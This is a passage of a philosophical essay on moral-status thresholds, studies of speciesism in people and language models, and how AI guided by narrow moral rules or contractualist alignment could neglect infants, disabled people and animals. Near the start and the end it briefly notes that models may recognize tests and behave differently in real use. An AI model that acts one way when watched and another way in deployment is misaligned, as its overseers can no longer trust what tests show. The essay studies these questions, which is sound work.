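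*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* makes two objections to this. The first is that a vague region has edges too, so the problem returns for two nearly identical beings on either side of an edge. This is not decisive, because the edges may themselves be vague. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes a borderline case of baldness, yet plenty of men are clearly not bald.

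The other objection is stronger. Vagueness is tolerable when little depends on it, as when a parent tells a child to come in when it gets dark, but a great deal depends on moral status. McMahan wrote that the threshold separating those who command respect from those who don't is "not so much a line as a chasm", and it is hard to accept that an arbitrary choice should decide which side someone is on. He proposed an intermediate moral status for beings near the line.

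Comparisons with other sharp changes don't help much either. Water cools by degrees but freezes at a particular temperature, and physics explains why. A student passes an exam at 50 percent because the examiners chose that mark. No law of nature fixes the point at which a being comes to deserve full protection, and if people fixed it by convention, they could exclude whomever they liked.

Kagan tries to avoid a threshold by proposing that any being with some autonomy has some rights, and that more autonomy brings stronger rights. According to *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, he still has to say when autonomy begins, because it depends on abilities that also come in degrees, such as remembering information and choosing between preferences. Kagan also ends up recognizing a limited number of levels of status for practical reasons, which brings thresholds back.

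### Equality or superiority

*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* concludes that theories need thresholds, but that the thresholds are arbitrary, so not much should depend on them. A being just above the line may have a somewhat higher status than one just below it, but any large difference in status has to come from how far beings are from the line.

This has a surprising consequence for people who think that all persons are equal and that persons rank far above animals. Suppose a dolphin scores 4, a three-year-old child 6 and an ordinary adult 10, with the threshold at 5. The argument then goes:

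1. The dolphin and the child are close to the threshold on opposite sides, so the child's interests can't count for much more than the dolphin's.
2. The child and the adult are equals, so their interests count the same.
3. So the adult's interests can't count for much more than the dolphin's either.

To keep a large gap in status between the adult and the dolphin, one has to deny step 2 and say that the adult ranks above the child. Few people will do that, so the paper rejects the large gap. Persons might still come first when similar interests are at stake. But minor medical improvements or entertainment could not justify harming dolphins or great apes, and protecting their habitat could sometimes outweigh the expansion of commercial farming.

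A defender of the chasm could question the scores, since it is far from obvious that a dolphin is nearly as capable as a three-year-old. Perhaps all animals fall well short of the threshold. But children cross it as they grow up, so wherever the line is, some child is just short of it and another is just past it. Most people think these two children matter equally, which is hard to explain if moral status depends on reason, whatever dolphins are like.

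The proposal also does not help newborns, who are further from the threshold in reasoning ability than dolphins are. A theory that counted only reason would rank a dolphin nearly level with an adult human and a newborn well below both.

### Whom people rescue

Psychologists have tested how much people's judgments of moral status depend on a being's capacity to reason and how much they depend on its species. In *Humans first*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) recruited 296 Americans online and analyzed the answers of 250. They excluded most of the others for still rating the minds of the chimpanzees in the study below those of the humans after reading that they were the same. Including these participants did not change the pattern of results.

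The participants read about scientists who were studying how mentally impaired humans and chimpanzees solve puzzles. Some of each species had "lower mental capacity", meaning they were not self-aware, could not tell right from wrong, and could not plan. The others had "higher mental capacity", meaning they had some language, some self-awareness, a basic sense of right and wrong, and the ability to make simple plans. The text stressed that a human and a chimpanzee at the same level had exactly the same capacities, and that all of them could suffer equally.

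Each participant then considered six dilemmas in which two individuals had a fatal disease and there was medicine for only one. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely save the first) to 7 (definitely save the second), where 4 meant that saving either was equally right.

In each case, most people chose to save the human. When both the human and the chimpanzee had the lower capacity, 77 percent chose the human, and when both had the higher capacity, 78 percent did. Even when only the chimpanzee had the higher capacity, 66 percent chose the human and 14 percent chose the chimpanzee.

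Species therefore mattered more than mental capacity, but capacity also had some effect. When the choice was between two humans, 67 percent said it was equally right to save either and 32 percent chose the more capable one. When it was between two chimpanzees, 48 percent chose the more capable one. Caviola and colleagues point out that giving more weight to mental capacity in animals than in humans could itself be speciesist.

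They then ran a second study with 253 people, in which some of the chimpanzees had minds at or above the ordinary human level. When the chimpanzee was more capable than the human, 53 percent of people still leaned toward the human and 29 percent toward the chimpanzee. When the choice was between two humans, 51 percent now leaned toward the more capable one. So the preference for humans weakens as the animals become more capable, and people seem more willing to choose between humans when the differences in ability are larger.

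Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming Speciesist*, found a clearer preference for ability in choices between people. They told participants a story in which magical snow had made some humans and monkeys very clever and others much less so, then asked which of two sinking boats to save. The 64 American adults clearly favored the clever person over the less clever one, whereas the 58 American children on average favored neither. In Spain, both adults and children favored the clever person, but the adults tended to save the other boat when it held five less clever people.

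These experiments don't quite test the range property. The less capable humans in the first study could not plan or judge right from wrong, so most theories based on reason would place them below the threshold. The choice between two humans was therefore between someone like Clara and someone who could reason a little. Two thirds of the participants treated the two as equals, which supports the ordinary view that Clara has full moral status more than it supports any theory based on reason. Some of the others may have thought that the more capable person would lose more by dying, not that the less capable one had a lower status.

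The experimenters say they don't believe cognitively impaired humans have exactly the same mental capacities as any animal. They stipulated equal capacities to separate the effects of species and ability, much as philosophers do.

### What language models chose

Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, gave the disease dilemmas to seven large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and asked for an answer to each dilemma 50 times.

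When the human and the chimpanzee had equal capacities, every model gave the middle answer every time. When the chimpanzee was more capable, five of the seven models favored it and the other two gave the middle answer. Six of the seven favored the more capable of two humans, all more strongly than people did on average.

The table gives average answers on the scale from 1 to 7, where a low number favors the individual named first. The appendix of *Speciesism in AI* swaps two of the human averages, so the figures for people in these three columns come from the original study. The last column comes from a different experiment, described in the next paragraphs.

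| | Less capable human or more capable chimpanzee | More capable human or less capable chimpanzee | More capable human or less capable human | Preference for humans over dogs (maximum 15.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.65 | 1.72 | 3.24 | 9.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.00 | 1.72 | 1.96 | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.00 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 14.5 |
| GPT-4o | 6.26 | 1.28 | 1.76 | 15.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.86 | 1.00 | 1.48 | 14.4 |
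| Grok 3 | 6.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 15.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3 | 6.80 | 1.02 | 2.36 | 13.4 |

Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models gave weight to cognitive capacity and not to species as such. The table mostly fits this. A model that weighed only capacity should favor a more capable chimpanzee as strongly as a more capable human. DeepSeek-R1 did, but five of the others favored the more capable human more strongly than the more capable chimpanzee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored the human in one case and neither in the other.

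### One human or a hundred dogs

The researchers also gave the models an older set of dilemmas, in which two boats are sinking, one carrying humans and the other dogs or pigs, and only one can be saved. Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) had used these dilemmas to compare adults with children aged five to nine. Most adults would save one human over 100 dogs, whereas children often chose several dogs over one human, and most children would save ten pigs over one human.

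The scoring gives more weight to choices that sacrifice more animals. Saving one human instead of one dog scores 1, instead of two dogs 2, instead of ten about 4.3, and instead of a hundred 7.6. Someone who always saves the human gets the maximum score of about 15, and someone with no preference scores 0. For dogs, children averaged 0.2 and adults 9.9. Four of the seven models scored the maximum, and the lowest model score was 13.4. For pigs, six models scored the maximum.

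So the models favored humans over animals much more than people did in this experiment, and less than people did in the other. Only the disease dilemmas describe each individual's capacities, so a model that gives weight to capacity could be assuming the usual difference between the humans and dogs in the boats. Jotautaitė and colleagues add that someone might save the human because she will probably live longer or because other people depend on her.

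Capacity can't explain Llama 4 Maverick's answers, though. It gave the middle answer to all six disease dilemmas, even when one individual was much more capable than the other, yet it always saved one human over a hundred dogs. In the boat dilemmas, the models usually chose the neutral option when the choice was between one dog and one pig, so they didn't always avoid it. Llama 4 Maverick's answers in one experiment or the other may depend mainly on how the question was worded.

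The models' stated opinions did not suggest that they would leave a hundred dogs to drown. On a questionnaire that asks, for example, whether humans may use animals however they want, the models averaged between 1.8 and 3.3 out of 7, while people averaged 3.6. Higher scores mean more speciesist attitudes.

There are several reasons to be careful with these results. The disease dilemmas emphasize mental capacity and mention little else that distinguishes the two patients, so a model might have relied on capacity only for that reason. The researchers did not test whether the models would have favored, say, the taller patient if the text had emphasized height. They also used questions designed for people, with little variation in the wording. These questions were probably in the models' training data, and some models may recognize when they are being tested. Fifty answers to the same question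 show how consistent a model is, but they are not fifty independent opinions, and they don't show how it would answer a rephrased question. All seven models date from 2024 or 2025, and their developers have released newer ones since.

In their dilemmas, Jotautaitė and colleagues also asked the models only whom to save, so a model's preference for the more capable patient leaves open whether it would consider killing either patient equally wrong. Someone can think it better to save the more capable of two patients without thinking that anyone may kill the other for his organs. In earlier work on harm, Caviola and other psychologists found that people are more willing to harm animals than humans, even when the humans are severely cognitively impaired or in a persistent vegetative state.

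## An AI guided only by respect for rational agents

The models in those experiments learned from a vast mixture of human writing, and their developers then trained them to meet many different standards at once. No AI system is known to follow a single moral theory. But a developer could try to build one that did, and respect for rational agents would be a natural choice. An AI that respected rational agents would not deceive people, coerce them or use them as tools, and these are among the things people fear most from a powerful machine. The worry is that it would have no such reason to spare anyone who cannot reason. The argument goes:

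1. The AI gives weight to a being's interests for that being's own sake only if the being is a rational agent.
2. Newborns are not yet rational agents, and some other human beings may never be.
3. So the AI gives weight to these humans' interests only as far as rational agents care about them or gain from them.
4. Some of these humans have nobody who cares much about them, and nobody gains from looking after them.
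5. So the AI gives their interests little or no weight.

Step 2 assumes that a rational agent is a being that can reason now. A developer who accepted Kain's reading of Kant, or the argument from kinds, would reject that assumption. Step 4 is a claim about people's circumstances, and it is true of the man in the institution whom nobody visits.

A person who holds the same theory would be less dangerous than the AI, because she probably loves her children and would pick up a starving baby whatever her theory implied. An AI guided only by the principle would have no such feelings to correct it. Kant's warning that cruelty dulls people's sympathy would not protect anyone here either, because the AI has no sympathy.

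### One place on a ward

In one hypothetical case, a city's health service lets an AI assign the last place on a hospital ward to one of two men of the same age with pneumonia. Ben has a job, a wife and two small children. The man in the institution has never been able to reason, but he enjoys his meals and the radio, and he panics when he can't breathe. In the first version of the case, the place would cut either man's risk of dying from 40 percent to 10 percent. In the second, it would help the man in the institution just as much, but it would cut Ben's risk only from 2 percent to 1 percent.

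Choosing Ben in the first version would not show that the AI had ignored the other man, because many people who think the two are equals would also choose Ben, for his children's sake. The second version is a better test. Over a hundred such cases, giving the places to people like the man in the institution would prevent about thirty deaths, while giving them to people like Ben would prevent about one.

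| Rule the AI follows | Equal need | Ben needs it much less |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for those who can reason now | Ben | Ben |
| Bargain for mutual advantage | Ben | Ben, unless enough bargainers object |
| Scanlon's principles, with trustees | Either, perhaps by lot | The man in the institution |
| Equal respect for members of a rational kind | Either, perhaps by lot | The man in the institution |
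| Caring | Unclear | The man in the institution |

Under the unmodified Kantian rule, even Ben's one percentage point is a reason to choose him, while the other man's thirty points are not. The AI could still take account of nurses who would be upset to see the other man die, but that protection shrinks as machines replace the nurses. *AI’s Innate Bias Against Animals* (2025), an essay in the science magazine Nautilus, describes a similar danger on farms. Farm workers occasionally see something they can't bear and report it to animal welfare organizations, but these reports may stop once a farm is fully automated.

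When the two men's needs are equal, a bargain gives Ben the place, because he works and pays taxes and the other man has nothing to offer. In the second version, the other bargainers would lose very little by giving up the place, and the AI would have to find out whether enough of them minded the man's death to insist on a rule that would save him.

On Scanlon's theory, a trustee can claim treatment on the man's behalf because the man would benefit from it. His objection to dying is far stronger than Ben's objection to a slightly higher risk. When their needs are equal, the fact that Ben has a family doesn't clearly settle who should be treated. Ben's wife and children can object to losing him, but each of them would lose less than the man who died, and Scanlon doesn't let them add their objections to Ben's.

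An AI would have difficulty following this theory because Scanlon gives the man a trustee on the basis of the tie of birth, and an AI has no such tie to anyone. An AI applying the theory on behalf of human beings can count the tie as theirs, but one working out what it owes to others itself is in the position of McMahan's Martians. The rational-kind rule avoids this difficulty, since an AI can recognize that the man belongs to a kind that normally reasons. But that rule would also make an infant with anencephaly Ben's equal, even though the infant could gain nothing from being on the ward.

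Under a caring rule, the man in the second version gets the place because he needs it more and was some mother's child. The rule's implications are less clear when their needs are equal. Ben's children depend on him, but the other man depends entirely on the health service. If a developer told the AI to protect existing relationships, it would choose Ben. If it made that choice across a city, people without families would always go to the back of the line.

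So far both men want only aid, but the first rule would permit much worse than leaving the other man without a place. If Ben needed a kidney, an AI following that rule would see nothing about the other man himself as a reason not to take one of his.

### Persons who feel nothing

Theories that base moral status on rationality may also include beings that most people would leave out. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that an AI system with no feelings or experiences could in principle be a person on Rawls's account, because neither of his two moral powers, a sense of justice and a conception of the good, requires sentience.

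The sense of justice looks like the harder case, because Rawls's citizens must act *from* principles of justice and not merely in line with them, which seems to require an inner motive. But Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that the distinction's role in Rawls's theory is to separate reliable citizens from those who would abandon the principles as soon as it suited them. An AI could be reliable in this sense, and researchers could test whether it was, for example by simulating votes in which it was sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority.

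They describe an artist who is devoted to her work and doesn't care whether she is happy. She has a conception of the good, a view of what makes her life go well, that isn't about feelings. Rawls doesn't weigh citizens' claims by how intensely they want things, either. An AI whose aim was scientific discovery could use income to buy computing power, much as a human scientist uses a grant.

The obvious objection is that nothing can be good or bad *for* something that feels nothing. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that on some accounts of welfare, achievements or satisfied desires are good for someone whether or not she feels anything. Rawls wanted a conception of the person that citizens with different philosophies could share, so he can't assume that those accounts are false. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar add that it would be paternalistic to tell an agent that its own goals are not good for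 it. This reply is weaker, because one can be paternalistic only toward someone who has a good of her own, and the objector doubts that the agent has one.

They don't think any present system has the two powers. They also don't expect future systems to acquire them by accident, and think developers would probably have to design for them deliberately. If developers did, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar see four possible responses:

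- *Revise*: add a requirement of sentience to Rawls's account, while trying to keep it neutral between philosophies.
- *Reject*: give up the account for one that relies on disputed claims about what persons are.
- *Extend*: treat artificial persons as citizens on the same terms as human beings.
- *Rethink*: accept that they are persons, but work out afresh what persons of such different kinds would owe each other.

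They argue against adding a sentience requirement. Philosophers disagree deeply about what sentience is, so the requirement would not stay neutral. It would also give a faint feeling enormous importance. An AI that already had both moral powers would go from having no moral standing to being an equal citizen if an upgrade made it as sentient as a shrimp. If the requirement demanded more sentience than a shrimp has, people who feel pleasure and pain only weakly might rank below everyone else.

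Rejecting the account would mean giving up a political theory designed for societies with deep disagreements, though Lazar briefly defended that option in earlier work. Extending it would ignore how different artificial persons would be from human ones. An AI might copy itself a thousand times and then merge the copies, which makes it unclear how many votes it should have. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar tentatively favor rethinking the account. Some legislators want to settle the matter in advance, and since 2022 a dozen American states have considered bills that would deny legal personhood to AI systems.

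The paper mostly uses footnotes to discuss the human beings and animals that Rawls had trouble including. Animals have interests that give them moral claims on people, who owe them compassion and humanity. But animals lack the two powers, so they stand outside justice, and nobody owes them a justification. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar repeat Rawls's reason for including children, and note that Kittay and Nussbaum, among others, found his treatment of severe intellectual disability inadequate. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar admit that his threshold produces hard cases, but say that it at least makes sense, since someone below it cannot take part as a citizen in a cooperative society.

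On this view, a machine that has never felt anything could have a claim of justice to a vote and a fair share of income, while what justice requires for the man in the institution remains an open question. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar could fairly reply that Rawls's account was never meant to cover everything that matters morally, and that they don't deny the importance of suffering. But the AI in the argument above is guided only by respect for rational agents. If it had to cut the power during a heat wave to either the hospital ward or a data center where an artificial person was doing research, it would see a reason to avoid delaying the research but no reason to keep the man breathing.

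They also think an agent that reasons and behaves as people do should get the benefit of the doubt, because examining it would be insulting. They cite Carter, whose idea of refusing to look inside people offered little to those below the threshold, and their version has the same weakness. A fluent machine would be presumed a person because of how it talks and acts, but somebody would still have to decide whether the man in the institution, who doesn't talk, meets the threshold.

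### Alignment by agreement

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act on the right goals or values. Since people disagree about values, some researchers propose aligning AI with what people would agree to. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) starts from an ideal in which everyone affected by a decision negotiates with full information and unlimited time. Because this is impossible in practice, the paper proposes that an AI estimate the result, using simple rules for ordinary cases and simulating a negotiation when the case is unusual or the stakes are high.

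One way they suggest to measure the ideal outcome comes from the mathematician John Nash. It multiplies together how much each affected agent gains from an arrangement compared with having no agreement. The best arrangement has the largest product. In the earlier example, Ana and Ben can gain 10 units by working together. If only the two of them count, the best split is 5 each, for a product of 25, whereas 7 and 3 would give 21.

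A third party, Clara, contributes nothing but would benefit from some of the 10 units. If she is on the list of affected agents, leaving her with nothing makes the product 5 × 5 × 0, which is zero. The product is highest, at about 37, when each of the three gets 3⅓ units. If she isn't on the list, her gain isn't counted and she gets nothing. The person who draws up the list therefore decides whether Clara gets an equal share or none.

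Levine and colleagues describe their ideal in two ways that give different answers about Clara. They say that all individuals potentially affected by a decision would ideally take part, which would include her. But they also define a contract as an agreement that self-interested agents freely join because each does better than under the best alternative. Ana and Ben would each get 5 units without Clara and only 3⅓ with her, so self-interested bargainers would leave her out. They note that one could use a different standard, such as Scanlon's. They do not discuss infants, people with severe disabilities or animals in the main text.

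Two of its suggestions could help them. When bargaining would be too burdensome, the AI could add up benefits using fixed weights, and the researchers say that weighting everyone's welfare equally might be a reasonable default. If "everyone" included the man in the institution, he would get the place on the ward in the second version. They also suggest having several AI systems, each representing a different group of people, debate a decision before a human committee accepts or rejects the result. One of them could serve as Clara's trustee, but someone would first have to decide that she should have one.

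The researchers also want the AI to save effort. From the benefit it expects, it subtracts the effort each method takes, including the effort of finding out what people want. When it simulates a negotiation, it may fill in missing details with reasonable assumptions. Finding out what someone wants takes the most effort when they can't say, so an AI might rely on assumptions most often in their case. It could still justify a long visit to someone who doesn't speak if the visit would improve the outcome enough to outweigh the effort. But the AI has to estimate beforehand how much it would learn. Its estimate would probably come from what strangers have written about such people, and Kittay complains that philosophers already rely too much on strangers' descriptions.

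In an experiment, Levine and colleagues gave language models 120 easy cases and 120 hard ones, in which breaking a familiar rule would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects. For example, an AI agent might have to decide whether to open a protected file belonging to a research partner whom nobody can reach. Judged by the answers the researchers thought correct, models told to follow rules did badly on the hard cases, and models told to simulate a negotiation did almost perfectly, because they could reason that the partner would have agreed. Reasoning this way about Clara is more dangerous, because she can't complain afterward that the guess was wrong. But as long as she is on the list, the method doesn't permit doctors to take her bone marrow to cure other people's rashes, because that would leave her worse off.

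*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticizes the common proposal that AI should maximize the sum of everyone's preferences. In the version due to the economist John Harsanyi, the AI adds up each person's utility, multiplied by a weight:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

A baby doesn't state preferences, but the paper points out that a parent's preferences can include concern for their child. If the sum includes such preferences, the baby counts through them. If each person listed has a weight of 1, and a mother and a father each care about their baby's welfare 0.8 times as much as their own, the baby's welfare enters the sum with a weight of 1.6, which is more than either parent's. The welfare of the man in the institution has a weight of zero, unless strangers care about him. This is step 3 of the argument in mathematical form.

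The paper suggests several alternatives to simple addition. Developers could train an AI on judgments from people it might harm most, or give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. They could also give some people a veto, as Scanlon's theory might for writers whose work an AI could copy. None of this directly helps someone who can't make a judgment or an objection. But the paper also says that the preferences researchers collect are usually just information about what people care about. If so, a newborn's lack of recorded preferences is a gap in the evidence and doesn't show that he has no claim.

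The paper proposes that developers align a personal assistant with the ideal of a good assistant, one that respects the values of others as well as its user's and may refuse to harm others. Respect for people's values doesn't tell the assistant how to treat someone who has no values it can recognize. The refusal to harm others would protect that person if "others" includes them.

### Animals and the principles developers publish

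The Nautilus essay argues that AI should be designed with animals in mind. Humans raise and kill more than 200 billion vertebrates a year, mostly in crowded conditions, and AI will affect how many there are and how they live. Some AI companies already advertise systems for keeping more animals in the same space. Language models also learn from texts that mainly treat animals as property or food. According to the essay, developers work hard to reduce bias against groups of people but make no comparable effort for animals. The essay refers readers to *AI alignment: The case for including animals*, a 2025 paper by Tse, Moret, Ziesche and Singer. Jotautaitė and colleagues, whose dilemmas suggested that models may weigh mental capacity, also want alignment research to include non-human moral patients.

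In tests reported in the essay, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were asked in 2023 about the ethics of a farmer who poisons his neighbor's farm. When the animals were chickens, pigs or fish, the models usually mentioned the harm to the neighbor but not the harm to the animals. For fish, the closest they came was a remark about environmental damage. An AI guided only by respect for rational agents would give the same answer, because it would see the poisoning as a wrong to the neighbor and not to the animals. When asked about a fish farm again in November 2025, ChatGPT listed the suffering and death of the fish among the ethical issues.

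These were small tests of two companies' products, and a model can easily mention the suffering of fish in an essay answer. The models still gave recipes for any animal except cats and dogs. But the answers changed within two years, which suggests that whatever produced the earlier ones was not permanent. The essay argues that a household robot should not impose a vegan diet on a family, partly because the family would soon replace the robot, but that it should still try to move the family a little in that direction.

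The essay also points out a legal gap. British law makes it an offense for "a person" responsible for an animal to neglect its needs, so if AI ran every part of a farm, it might be unclear who had committed the offense.

Some developers publish the principles they train their models on. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its document a constitution. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe it as a general account of the model's character, values and aims that goes far beyond a list of rules. They quote a line saying that Claude should benefit the businesses and people who use it and also "the world at large". That includes the man in the institution, every newborn, and arguably animals. The line alone doesn't specify how much a user's wishes should count against the interests of someone who will never use the model, but it does give Claude an aim beyond respecting rational agents.

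Published principles also depend on the people who apply them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* warns that if most of the people who judge a model's answers don't notice a certain kind of discrimination, training will almost certainly produce a model that causes harm. Someone who has never met a person with a profound disability may not notice when an answer treats such a person's life as worth little.

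### Adding what the rule leaves out

A defender of the rule could dispute step 4 instead, since rational agents care about infants. Nearly all parents love their children, and most adults would be horrified by cruelty to any baby. An AI that respects people must take account of what they care about, which is probably enough to protect almost all newborns in practice.

But respecting someone doesn't mean giving weight to everything she wants. Ana may want strangers in institutions to have good care. An AI that respects her must let her give them money and must not lie to her about how they live. It doesn't follow that her wish gives the man a claim to a hospital place that Ben also wants. She could equally want the place to go to someone who shares her religion, and the AI should ignore that wish. To explain why only the first wish should count, the defender would have to say that the man's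 life matters, and the rule doesn't allow that as a reason.

The reply also relies on the fact that humans evolved to care for helpless children. If artificial persons became numerous, many of the rational agents the AI respected would never have been children or had any. They might love infants, but nobody could assume that they would.

The other repair is to add a duty to aid those who cannot reason. Its effect depends on how strong the duty is, which Rawls left open. If the AI turned to this duty only after satisfying every claim of a rational agent, it would still give the place to Ben to reduce his risk by one percentage point. A duty of aid also does not cover the kidney case, so the developer would need to add a duty not to harm the man, strong enough to outweigh Ben's need.

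These duties would have to be duties *to* the man. If the AI owed it only to Ana to look after him, she could release it from the duty. A developer can add duties to the man, and most people would want them added. But the AI would then be counting the man's interests for his own sake, so it would no longer be guided only by respect for rational agents. This repair therefore avoids the conclusion by giving up step 1.

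### Whether care needs a vulnerable body

Perhaps no added duty would be enough, because an AI can't be hungry, ill or afraid of dying, and only beings who can suffer these things can really care for others who do. MacIntyre's account of morality gives this idea some support, because an AI was never a helpless child and owes nobody for past care.

Some of what Howells-Whitaker and Lazar say about artificial persons seems to support it too. Rawls thought that people have reason to accept rules of justice because they are roughly equal in power, can hurt each other and need the same scarce resources. An AI that could copy itself and needed only electricity and computers might have no such reason. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite Aristotle's remark that gods do not need to live in the city. An AI that followed Gauthier's theory, and was strong enough to need nobody, would have no reason to bargain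 even with Ana, which would put her in Clara's position.

This is a good objection to building an AI that respects others only for its own advantage, but a much weaker one to building an AI that cares about them. Parents don't care for infants out of fear of retaliation, and their care has never depended on rough equality of power. Unequal power between people and machines therefore doesn't show that machines can't care for people.

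Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that valuing other people is more than having warm feelings toward them. On their view, an AI could value someone if, when deciding what to do, it reliably gave weight to how that person's life goes, for that person's own sake. Many people will think this leaves something out, since a daughter who visited her father every week but felt nothing for him would not seem to love him. But the man in the institution needs somebody to notice that he can't breathe and do something about it, and it isn't obvious that this requires feeling. Having a body is clearly not sufficient for it, since the people who shut disabled people away and forgot about them had bodies.

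A stronger argument for the importance of having a body is that it teaches people what to look for. A nurse who has had pneumonia knows what breathlessness is like. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest that an AI trained on vast amounts of human writing might understand our point of view better than we could understand its own. This is plausible for people who write. Newborns and the man in the institution have written nothing, and much of the writing about people like him is by people who never spent a day with one. An AI would therefore have to learn about him largely by watching him, as his carers do, and noticing when he stiffens and what calms him. Kittay says that care is complete only when the person accepts it, and a machine with the right principles could still get this wrong.

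Whether an AI could learn this is partly a practical question. Researchers can run the same system through thousands of simulated cases, which they can't do with a nurse, and see whether it still helps patients who can't thank it or complain. But a system may recognize a test and behave differently on a real ward. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also say that current language models are much better at analyzing moral questions than at acting consistently on the answers. For example, a model might explain well why the man in the institution matters and still give the place to Ben on a busy night.
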